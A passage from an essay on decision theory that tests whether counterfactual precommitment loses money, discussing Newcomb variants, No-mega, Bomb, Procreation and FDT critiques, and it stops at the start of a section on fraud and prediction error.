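In Greene's ideal experiments, agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate. Greene argues that it would be absurd to blame a flu treatment for failing to cure people who only think they have the flu. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal similarly requires participants to know the rules and have good evidence of the predictor's accuracy.

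This standard removes the most likely source of loss for counterfactual precommitment, a bad prior. But a method that works only for people who know the true odds may be a poor one for everyone else. Greene also allows for a second kind of experiment, which ranks theories by how well they work for people with limited ability and time.

Test cases are useful whether the precommitter's beliefs are accurate or false. If a precommitter with accurate beliefs loses, the procedure is at fault. When the beliefs are false, a loss counts against the procedure only if a rival with the same false beliefs would have done better.

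A test of counterfactual precommitment also has to compare the payer's probabilities *before* the toss with the true ones. Suppose the coin was heavily loaded and the payer wrongly thought it fair. An experimenter who checked beliefs only after it landed tails would miss this mistake, because by then the payer and the refuser would both know the result.

A test case can also be unfair because the agent knows too much. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy student plays Newcomb's game, and the predictor has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further information about the box, so she should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT. The story was meant to mock two-boxers, but it isn't a Newcomb problem. Neal rules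 out such cases by requiring that nothing a participant knows changes how likely the prediction is to be correct, given either choice.

### Equal opportunities

Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that you can't infer who chose well from who got rich unless everyone had the same chances. In Wells's example, Bluecomb, the closed box contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged that you have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes only the closed box every month and gets rich. Green-eyed Green takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up richer despite leaving $1,000 in the open box each month, while Green does as well as Green could.

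Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the kind of brain the predictor rewards. Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner party at which the host offers CDT's supporters a five-star menu and EDT's supporters a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread. CDT's supporters eat better, but that isn't evidence for CDT.

Wells then tries to construct a case in which the opportunities are equal and EDT still loses. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying doesn't improve what is inside. A reliable predictor has already guessed which you will do and has set a light accordingly:

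| Box contains | Predictor expects you to | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Take it for free | On |
| Cheque | Pay for it | On or off at random |
| Invoice | Take it for free | On or off at random |
| Invoice | Pay for it | Off |

You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees the light on. If she pays for the box, that is evidence that the predictor expected her to, in which case the light could be on only if the box held a cheque. Paying therefore looks like a sure gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice, for an expected gain of about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she also pays, because paying has an expected loss of about $3,667 and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000.

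Before looking, she can tell that this would cost her an average of $2,000, so she pays $2,000 not to see the light, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains an average of $1,000.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which the claim is true. According to Ahmed, Wells's example could describe any of four problems, and in each of them EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though EDT's followers typically also have better opportunities. Ahmed also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's followers but end up worse off.

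Wells's case does not count against counterfactual precommitment, whoever is right about EDT. The EDT agent loses money because she updates on the light. Before seeing it, she would want to bind herself to look and then take the box for free. If she acted as she would have bound herself to, she would gain $1,000 on average, the same as the CDT agent.

The equal-opportunity standard is a problem for the argument that people should pay Omega because payers do better on average. Payers come out ahead only because, when the coin lands heads, Omega offers them $10,000 and offers refusers nothing. By Wells's standard, this shows that payers are lucky in the opportunities they get, not that they choose well.

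But eye colour is a bad comparison, because the way people decide doesn't affect their eye colour, but it does affect what Omega does. If a way of deciding brings someone better opportunities, comparing only people with equal opportunities hides part of its effect. It would be like judging a vaccine only by how sick infected people get, and ignoring how many infections it prevented.

A strict version of the standard would also leave nothing to test. Updating makes a difference only when someone's opportunities depend on what they would do in another branch, and the strict version rules out those cases. The standard is better suited to judging who is rational than who loses money.

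Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against the appeal to opportunity. In a Frankfurt case, a standard example in debates about free will, someone makes a choice unaided, but a hidden device would have forced the same choice if they had wavered. Philosophers who use these cases typically say the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to get the million.

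### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that a theory isn't to blame for disasters that happen only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham calls this the "Binding Principle". Their main example is Satan's Apple. If Eve could bind herself to stop after some number of pieces of the apple, ordinary decision theory would let her do so, and she could stay in Eden.

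Binding here means having an extra option, such as a contract that settles all your later choices at once, not having more willpower. Willpower wouldn't help Eve, because someone who follows ordinary decision theory at every step can't also stick to a plan that violates it.

In another case, Death has an appointment book that lists the city where a man will be tomorrow, based on a reliable prediction made weeks ago. In the version Meacham discusses, the man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and he is tired, hungry and thirsty. He can reach either city in an hour, night falls in five, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. If he follows CDT, each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards Damascus until he starts to worry that Death is there instead. He wastes four hours like this and then hurries to the nearer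 city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at once and spend those hours in a tavern.

The Binding Principle would excuse CDT here. It would also excuse EDT's losses in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in the Yankees bets, because an EDT agent who could bind herself early enough would avoid them. But it doesn't excuse CDT when the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes the prediction before the agent is born. The principle therefore strengthens the case for EDT over CDT, although it was meant to protect standard decision theory.

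Meacham rejects the principle because adding a contract changes the problem. If Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that shows only that she would have been fine in a different situation. Meacham compares this with a well-known reply to the story about Death, in which the man chooses his city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. That would give him an even chance of survival, but only because he now has a coin that the original story didn't give him. Being able to bind yourself is useful, but so is being omniscient, and nobody excuses a theory's failures on the ground that an omniscient person would avoid them.

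Meacham does accept a weaker principle, which is that no theory deserves blame for a result that every theory would produce without binding. To show that this doesn't rescue the standard theories, Meacham constructs one that avoids the disasters. It is called cohesive decision theory, and it ranks complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The score of a strategy *S* is

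CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. Here *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the agent's *initial* probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is the value she initially places on *w*. The colon can be read causally or evidentially, so there are two versions. The agent finds a strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her.

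This formula expresses counterfactual precommitment. What the agent has learned affects which act her strategy prescribes, but not how she ranks the strategies.

The meaning of "initial" isn't obvious. Using the first beliefs a person ever had would be arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, though nobody can look those up. Greene also points out that, on the causal version, planning to take one box helps only if the prediction hasn't happened yet, and someone with no evidence doesn't know the date. With a near-perfect predictor, she should plan to take one box only if she thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that the prediction is still to come, and it is hard to see where she would get that probability.

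Meacham admits two other problems. An agent who follows the evidential version leaves $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent. And under cohesive decision theory, the alcoholic in the earlier example should go to the bar, although she expects to drink there. The second is more worrying for anyone interested in real people, because the theory gets credit for plans they won't carry out.

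Wells adds a good argument against the Binding Principle. If two groups both lack the ability to bind themselves and one still does better, the missing ability can't explain the difference. The same applies to Omega's game, where neither payers nor refusers have a contract, but payers still average $4,950 more.

Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent could bind itself, but thinks that agents who have done so don't really decide anything when the time comes, because they execute the plan like automata. If you had no warning of a problem, you would need to have bound yourself for situations you had never heard of. Whether doing so benefits you depends on which situations you later meet.

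If updateful agents can cheaply bind themselves beforehand, they will, and they will then behave just like precommitters. So we can use a test case to tell the two apart only if updateful agents can't bind themselves, find it too expensive, or think of it too late.

### Whether the case could happen

Many philosophers have doubted that Newcomb's problem could ever arise. As Neal recounts, Ahmed called it "science-fictional" in 2014, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies the whole natural description. José Luis Bermúdez examined proposed real-life examples and denied that any qualified. He then challenged others to describe a real-life case fully, including how a rational person could come to hold the probabilities it requires.

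A test case should require that the recommended act be possible, partly because a theory could otherwise get credit for advice no one can follow. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a Floating Decision Theory that advises anyone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. This advice would work very well if anyone could follow it. Cohesive decision theory's advice to the alcoholic has a milder form of the same defect, so the requirement should cover psychological as well as physical possibility.

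Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor who needs no unusual powers. The predictor sorts people into groups using facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each group, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If she also predicts one box for a random 14% of the larger group, she correctly predicts 77% of each. EDT favours one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, so EDT and CDT disagree at 77%.

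She would need to know how often each group takes one box, and people's answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Neal suggests that she could deceive volunteers into thinking she already had a good record and then watch what they did. This would be possible, though expensive and unethical.

Shafir and Tversky ran an experiment along these lines in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, and the stakes were only about a dollar. They found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted the choices correctly about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

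Neal's verdict depends on how the prediction works. In the realistic cases, Neal argues that you should take both boxes, since nothing you decide now will change what is in them. Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may never be possible. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one, so CDT also recommends taking one box, much as in the cases that Cooper and colleagues study. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, you may do best by choosing at random.

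Philosophers still disagree about where realistic cases might occur. Reviewing a 2018 collection on Newcomb's problem in *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, Spencer suggests monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Neal considers prisoner's dilemmas and voting closer to a simpler, "impersonal" version of the problem, and advises against cooperating or voting if people care only about what the standard descriptions assume.

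Anyone who wants to pay Omega could also misread the 77% from Neal's groups. It measures how well the predictor does across the population, not how much her forecast would change if you changed your way of deciding. Someone who becomes a one-boxer overnight still has the same height and birthplace, so the predictor makes the same forecast as before.

An Omega that worked like this would give $10,000 on heads to members of groups that usually pay, including the members who wouldn't. Becoming a payer would cost you $100 on tails without changing what you receive on heads. An updateless agent who understood this would refuse to pay, unless it reasoned evidentially and took its own choice as a sign of which group it belonged to.

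### Whether the case has to be common

In the talk abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the philosopher Briggs argues that decision rules rarely lead to different choices. When they do, Briggs adds, people can often deal with the case by changing other parts of the problem's description, without settling which rule is right. That works as long as the new description still fits the choice someone faces.

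Frequency also matters for the more general reason that no method does best everywhere. *How can we compare decision theories?* illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Any strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against an opponent who never does, but any strategy that doesn't start by cooperating does worse than it could have against an opponent who cooperates until the first betrayal and then never again. So you can't call a strategy good without some idea of which opponents it will meet. The paper suggests judging decision theories by the problems people are likely to face in the real world.

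The best argument against demanding realism is that an extreme case can isolate a principle. Nesov removed repetition, reputation and doubt about Omega's honesty because each of them would give people a separate reason to pay. A more realistic case would restore some of them, and nobody could then tell which reason led people to pay.

Defenders also argue that weaker versions of Newcomb's problem are common in ordinary life. In the comments on the same LessWrong post, one reader expects that anyone who seems to be facing the problem is really the victim of a hoax. Another agrees that nobody will ever have good reason to think they face the exact problem, but thinks people often face probabilistic variants of it. Other people do treat you according to what they expect you would do. This reader argues that a theory that does well in all these weaker cases should also take one box in the extreme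 case that these approach.

Neal's analysis gives a reason to doubt the last step. Accuracy of 77% and accuracy of 99.99% may require quite different mechanisms, and on Neal's view the right choice depends on the mechanism, so the extreme case may differ in kind from the ordinary one. The same caution applies to reasoning from ordinary cases to extreme ones. Even if being trustworthy is beneficial in everyday life, that doesn't show that paying Omega is, because trustworthy people usually benefit in the situation they are actually in.

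Everyday cases also bring in other motives. A reader replying to Schwarz thinks that Newcomb-like problems come up all the time, when people decide whether to trust you. The next comment suggests that this may depend on too simple a view of what people want. People care about the other person, their own integrity and reputation, and punishing unfair offers, so someone who gives up $100 to keep a promise may have got what they wanted.

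A comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a man who buys a sedan for $10,000, trades it and $5 for a motorcycle, trades that and another $5 for a sports car, and sells the sports car for $9,995. His $15 loss looks like the result of a money pump, but he also had the use of three vehicles in four days, and may think that was worth the money.

### A checklist for test cases

A case is good evidence that counterfactual precommitment loses money to the extent that it meets these conditions:

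1. The payoffs depend on what people do or would do, and not on why they do it.
2. People understand the rules, and their probabilities before the crucial observation match the true ones. If not, the rival procedure has to work with the same mistakes.
3. The comparison begins before anyone has responded to how people decide, and it counts the branches that went well.
4. People can't cheaply bind themselves in advance.
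5. Somebody could set up the situation by known means, and people could carry out the policy when the time came.
6. The situation is common enough, or costly enough, that the losses exceed what the same way of deciding earns elsewhere.
7. The loss is in something people care about, and they get nothing else they value in exchange.

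## Invented cases in which the precommitter loses

Critics of counterfactual precommitment have invented many cases in which it seems to lose. Some cases add a second predictor who punishes whatever the first one rewards. Others have only one predictor and focus on the rare occasion when its prediction was wrong.

### No-mega

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who is as honest and accurate as Omega. No-mega works out whether you would have given Omega the $100 if you had never met No-mega. You get $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. No-mega doesn't ask you anything or offer you a choice.

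The same reader then imagined a magic box with a number *p* written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses the coin and makes the usual offer. Someone who would pay Omega averages $4,950 from Omega and gets nothing from No-mega. Someone who would refuse gets nothing from Omega and $10,000 from No-mega. Being a payer is therefore better when

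4,950 × (1 − *p*) > 10,000 × *p*

which means that *p* has to be below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another reader in the thread worked out 9/29, or about 0.31, but that calculation entered the $10,000 as 10 and the $100 as 1, when it should have been 0.1.

An updateless agent that can read the number on the box chooses the policy with the higher average payoff. If *p* is 0.2, it pays Omega and averages $3,960, compared with $2,000 for a refuser. If *p* is 0.5, it refuses and averages $5,000, compared with $2,475 for a payer. A payer can still meet No-mega and lose in that branch, but the agent loses on average only if it is wrong about *p*. For example, if it has never thought of No-mega, and No-mega comes out half the time, being a payer costs it an average of $2,525 per box. Yudkowsky said in the thread that he would collect from No-mega only if it asked what he would do *knowing* about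 No-mega.

As one reader noticed, someone who wants to pay Omega can't easily dismiss No-mega just because Omega is the one who turned up. No-mega counts if you go by the probabilities you held before meeting anyone. If you go by what you know now, you can ignore No-mega, but you also know that the coin landed tails, so paying just loses $100. To ignore No-mega and still pay, you have to take into account that you met Omega but disregard how the coin landed.

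The usual answer in the thread was that No-mega has an opposite, who gives $10,000 to people who *would* have paid Omega. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out and only Omega's offer matters. The same answer has been given to Newcomb's problem, where it has received more scrutiny.

### Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology

No-mega fits the general recipe in *How can we compare decision theories?*, which is to reward people for doing what a rival theory recommends in some other situation. In a 2022 post, Schwarz applied it to Newcomb's problem and called the result Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. Her decision doesn't depend on what you do with the boxes in front of you, so everybody takes both. People who would one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, and people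 who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, used the case in a June 2026 attack on FDT. A reply on LessWrong, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), answered with Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills the box only if you would *one*-box in the ordinary problem. Again, you can then take both boxes at no cost. With a perfect predictor, the three games pay as follows:

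| Game | Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | Would two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Who wins depends on which rows you add up. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, an earlier LessWrong post that describes the Revenge case under another name, adds up the top two. The two-boxer gets $1,002,000 and the one-boxer gets $1,001,000, so CDT wins by $1,000. If you add the bottom row as well, the one-boxer wins by $999,000. If you count only Revenge and Apology, they tie.

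So what matters is how often each game occurs. Suppose Newcomb's problem makes up a share *n* of the games people meet, Revenge a share *r* and Apology a share *a*. On average, one-boxers are then ahead by

999,000*n* − 1,000,000*r* + 1,000,000*a*

dollars per game. They fall behind only if Revenge is more common than Apology by a margin nearly as large as *n*. If there is no Apology, Revenge has to make up just under half of the games.

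An updateless agent who knew these shares would adjust to them. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a version of Revenge in which the simulated agent knows the demon is around. It takes both boxes in the simulation, and the real agent collects $1,001,000. In the comments, the author adds an example with unequal stakes, in which Newcomb's problem is played for $1,000 and Revenge for $1 billion. An agent that might be in either game would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing could win it the $1 billion.

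Revenge hurts such an agent only if the predictor simulates it with false beliefs about which games it might be in. The essay excludes cases like this from its class of fair problems, since someone who can deceive the agent can defeat any theory. One reader objected that agents who really might meet such predictors can't safely assume they know how common each kind is. That seems right, and it makes the exclusion less useful than it looks, because an agent with false beliefs about the games may still lose money, whether or not we blame its decision theory.

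### Does symmetry make the cases equally likely?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also argues that Revenge and Apology should get equal weight because they are mirror images. Their payoffs would then cancel out, and FDT would come out ahead because of Newcomb's problem.

*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* uses the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats Revenge as the mirror image of Newcomb's problem itself, says we can't justify thinking either is more likely, and finds that CDT wins by $1,000. Both pairings seem reasonable, so symmetry can't determine which one to use.

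The same problem arises with Omega, because the right choice depends on which imaginary beings you consider. If you give equal weight to Omega and No-mega, *p* is 0.5, which is above the break-even point of 0.33, so an updateless agent should refuse to pay. If you add No-mega's opposite with the same weight as No-mega, the agent should pay.

Simplicity might break the tie. You can describe Newcomb's problem without mentioning Revenge, but you can't describe Revenge without mentioning Newcomb's problem. A prior that favours simple hypotheses would therefore give Revenge less weight than Newcomb's problem, and about as much as Apology. This supports the pairing that FDT's defenders want. But the argument only compares descriptions, and changing one word in a description can greatly change how often the thing described happens. For example, "a bank that lends to people who would repay" and "a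 bank that lends to people who would default" differ by one word, but banks of the second kind are rare because they go out of business.

As the example suggests, defenders of precommitment probably do better without symmetry. The reader of Schwarz's post who finds Newcomb-like problems in everyday trust adds that vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wrote that nobody can say which disposition does better without more information about the world, so the two seem to agree on what kind of evidence would settle the question. The reader's claim is plausible for ordinary trust, but we can't infer much from it about Omega and No-mega, because someone who pays Omega gets nothing back.

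A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* calls it "a pretty big flaw" in updateless decision theory that the answer depends on the prior, and would like a theory that needs only a description of the situation at hand. Such a theory would presumably pay Omega and lose to No-mega regardless of which was more common, so anyone who cares about average earnings should prefer to know the odds.

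### Bomb

The case critics cite most often is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later game.

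CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. It reasons that if its decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have produced "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb.

MacAskill argues that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that you should take the best outcome when you know exactly what each option will bring. The predictor's error rate is the small chance that someone who would take Left finds a bomb there, not the chance that the bomb fails, so once you can see the bomb, taking Left means certain death.

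This is a certain loss in the branch that occurred. It is different from ending up behind a rival whatever happens, because people who would take Left nearly always find an empty box and save $100. To compare the two policies on average, let *e* be the predictor's error rate and let *B* be the amount, in dollars, that you would count as equivalent to burning to death. Suppose she predicts what you would do on seeing a bomb. Someone who would take Right then loses $100 with probability 1 − *e*, and someone who would take Left loses *B* with probability *e*. Left is the better policy when

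*e* × *B* < 100 × (1 − *e*)

At MacAskill's error rate, this holds for any *B* below about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If you count death as a loss of $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in Parfit's Hitchhiker, Left is the better policy only if the predictor is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 cases. With the 1% error rate of a typical Newcomb story, being willing to take Left would cost an average of $10,000 to save $99, so an updateless agent would take Right.

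The case therefore depends on an error rate that nobody could check. If eight billion people each played once a second, the predictor would make about one mistake every four million years. Anyone who saw a bomb would have much better reason to think they had been misinformed about the predictor than to think they had seen one of its mistakes.

One of MacAskill's readers also doubts that our horror at the case has much to do with FDT. The reader expects that most people wouldn't press a button that gives them $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. If so, people dislike tiny risks of terrible outcomes even when there is no predictor. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy if the predictor is wrong less than one time in eleven, and someone who sees the fine and takes Left anyway ends up $900 worse off than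 if they had taken Right. That choice still looks strange but no longer insane, and it is much closer to paying Omega.

### What defenders say about Bomb

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, accepts that the agent should take Left. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the cases this process could produce. In Bomb, for every agent who would take Left and finds a bomb there, a trillion trillion others would find the box empty. Demski compares complaining about that one agent's outcome to calling a good bet irrational because it lost.

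MacAskill doubts that earlier expectations are the right standard. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but prefers hummus after tasting both, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees with that choice, but points out that "choose whichever you turn out to like" also has the highest expected value beforehand.

Another defender compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. This comparison is weaker than Demski's because the passengers didn't know the plane would crash, while the person in front of the boxes can see the bomb. A closer comparison would be a passenger who sees the plane on fire and boards anyway. But being willing to board a burning plane doesn't prevent the fire. Taking Left could be justified because being someone who would take it, even at the sight of a bomb, keeps the bomb out of the box.

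The same defender has a better argument against Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you win, she owes you $2, but she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. If you lose, you owe her $1 and can walk away. People who would pay gain 50 cents on average, while people who would walk away gain nothing on average. Yet once you have lost, there is no uncertainty left, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should walk away. By the same principle, the rescued hitchhiker should not pay the driver. Anyone who thinks those debts are worth paying needs a narrower principle to argue that taking Left is a mistake.

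The original story also doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, and the real box would hold a bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake. Being willing to take Right on seeing a bomb would then make the agent no worse off in any other branch. As one reader points out, an updateless agent takes Right in this version and survives.

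The case is a problem only if the simulation saw a bomb too. Stuart Armstrong argues that you should then take Left, because you are almost certainly the simulation. Another reader replies that a selfish person should take Right, because if they are the simulation, they will vanish whatever they choose, and if they are real, Left will kill them.

Someone replied that this selfish person, before opening their eyes, would still have wanted to bind themselves to taking Left. But they had not done so, and both participants eventually agreed that taking Right could then be rational for them. This concession is significant because it limits the argument for taking Left to people who care equally about all their copies or who accept that an imaginary commitment binds them. The critics deny that such a commitment is binding.

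### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls some of FDT's recommendations insane, including refusing to pay a highly reliable blackmailer even $1, and doubts that FDT agents do better. Schwarz reports having refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions.

The doubt is mostly about how to measure success. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, someone who takes both always gets $1,000 more than someone who sees the same contents and takes one. One-boxers are richer only because they usually see a million dollars. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often have a higher average payoff across a population, but prefers to compare people who face the same situation, regardless of how they got there. CDT agents usually do better on that measure, though Schwarz admits having no proof that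 it is the better one. Like Wells's equal-opportunity standard, Schwarz's measure leaves out how often people get into good situations, so it can't show that precommitters lose money overall.

In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent in your position has children, while a CDT agent stays childless and is much happier.

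Several readers objected that the story is incoherent, because your father had a reason to have children only if his own existence depended on the same choice, and the same is true of each earlier generation until you reach an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz replied that you need only have *reason to believe* that your father faced the same choice.

Bentham's Bulldog argued about the case with Heighn, a defender of FDT, in a series of posts that includes *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Bentham's Bulldog says the miserable parents could have done better by following CDT. Heighn replies that the parents could only choose whether to have children, not whether to follow CDT.

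The more basic problem with Procreation is that the happy CDT agent had an FDT father and is free-riding on his sacrifice. If the father had followed CDT too, he would have stayed childless, and there would be no happy child to compare with anyone. A family in which everyone followed CDT would end after one generation. Whether that is worse than a long line of miserable people is a hard question, but it isn't about who ends up with more money.

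Schwarz also objects that nobody knows how to work out what FDT recommends. An FDT agent has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not in fact give. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* reports that Bentham's Bulldog made a similar complaint in 2026, and leaves the matter to specialists.

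In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski agrees that this is a serious problem, but thinks CDT and EDT also face it when an agent can prove things about its own choices. Demski also says that updateless choice avoids the problem in simple games, where the rules already specify what each policy earns. Omega's game is one of these, so the objection doesn't affect the $4,950, though it is still serious for FDT.

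Finally, Schwarz proposes a different rival, a CDT agent who cares about other people and has some pride. Someone who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours could build this one, and it would cooperate and stand up to threats without any special decision theory. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT. A reader objected that changing what agents want removes the standard for comparing decision theories. But Schwarz's rival is more relevant for a comparison with real people, since few people are purely selfish.

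### Keeping faith with a past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) tries to end a years-long disagreement about such cases by giving up the claim that taking Left is rational. It proposes that you make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. When a hard case comes up, you keep the commitment out of loyalty to your past self, much as you might keep a promise.

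The essay illustrates this with a version of Bomb in which the Right box holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. The predictor predicts what the narrator would do on seeing a live bomb in Left. The narrator sees the bomb, panics and nearly takes Right. But beforehand they would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to avoid the cleaning, so they take Left and die, thinking that bad luck is no excuse for betraying their past self.

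MacAskill suggests something similar within ordinary decision theory. We can ask which acts are best and which kind of person it is best to be, and the answers can conflict. It may be good to be someone who cooperates, even if cooperating on a given occasion is the wrong act. The commitment essay argues that this distinction doesn't go far enough, because it gives you no reason to pay Omega. Once you know that the coin landed tails and could never have landed any other way, you no longer gain anything by being a payer.

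Describing the behaviour as loyalty makes it easier to understand, though MacAskill and Schwarz could accept that description and still call the act irrational. It also raises the possibility that loyal people get something they value in return. But it doesn't change the payoffs. The person who takes Left still burns, and the policy still saves hours of cleaning in nearly every other case.

The proposal also addresses a slightly different question. Someone who has really made the great commitment has bound themselves beforehand, or at least acquired a disposition, which doesn't help a person who never made it and is already looking at the bomb. The essay calls the commitment "tautologically beneficial", but binding yourself can influence only predictions that nobody has made yet, as Soares and Fallenstein's self-rewriting agent shows. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, so making the commitment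 today can't cause her to leave out the bomb, but it may cause you to take it.

It is also unclear whether people can precommit in this way. The essay compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, and acknowledges that it is an empirical question whether anyone could hold to it in Bomb. A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that it works even for household chores, because if you resolve today to wash the dishes tomorrow, you will still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

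### How the cases do as tests

No-mega and Newcomb's Revenge are fair by the earlier checklist because they reward people for what they would do, whatever their reasons. But nobody has reason to think such cases are common. A researcher could run a crude version of Newcomb's Revenge by asking people what they would do in Newcomb's problem and then giving money to the two-boxers. One-boxers would lose, but only because the researcher chose to pay the two-boxers.

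Bomb is a weaker example. Nobody could have good evidence for the predictor's error rate, and few people could carry out the policy. The comparison also starts after the prediction, so it leaves out all the cases in which the predictor left the box empty. In Procreation, the payoffs depend on which decision theory a person's father followed, and fathers don't reliably pass their decision theory on to their children.

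Readers of Schwarz's post proposed two cases that somebody could set up. In one, three identical autopilots fly a plane by majority vote, so that a fault in one does no harm. The reader who proposed it reasons that a CDT autopilot would calculate that its vote matters only if both of the others have failed. In that case the plane should land at the nearest airport, because flying on with a single working autopilot is too risky. All three may therefore vote to land, although nothing is wrong. The same reader thought an FDT autopilot would do even worse and crash, because supposing a different output now means supposing different outputs throughout the flight, which would contradict the instruments. Schwarz didn't see why it would crash, and found CDT's answer perplexing. An autopilot that chose a policy, with a command for every instrument reading, would fly the plane normally.

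In the other case, Alice pays a dog walker called Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She explains that she paid him $20 only because she predicted that he would return the $9 if she asked. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. If Alice is always right, people who would return the money end up with $11 and people who would keep it end up with $10.

But suppose Alice is a normal person who makes mistakes, and she asks for money back only from people she has paid $20. If she is equally good at predicting who would return the $9 and who would keep it, returning it is the better policy only if she is right more than ten times in eleven. If she is right 75% of the time, people who would return it average $10.75 and people who would keep it average $12.50. An updateless Fred who knew this would keep the money. If he wrongly believed that Alice was never mistaken, he would return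 the $9 and lose an average of $1.75 compared with a CDT agent who believed the same thing.

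## False claims, weak prediction and wrong priors

Fred loses money because he trusts Alice's predictions too much. Nesov rules out such mistakes by stipulating that Omega never lies, hardly ever mispredicts and tosses a fair coin. A real stranger who asks for $100 might lie, predict badly or use a biased coin, so we need to know how far each of Nesov's assumptions can fail before people who pay do worse than people who refuse.

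### How much fraud and error a payer can afford

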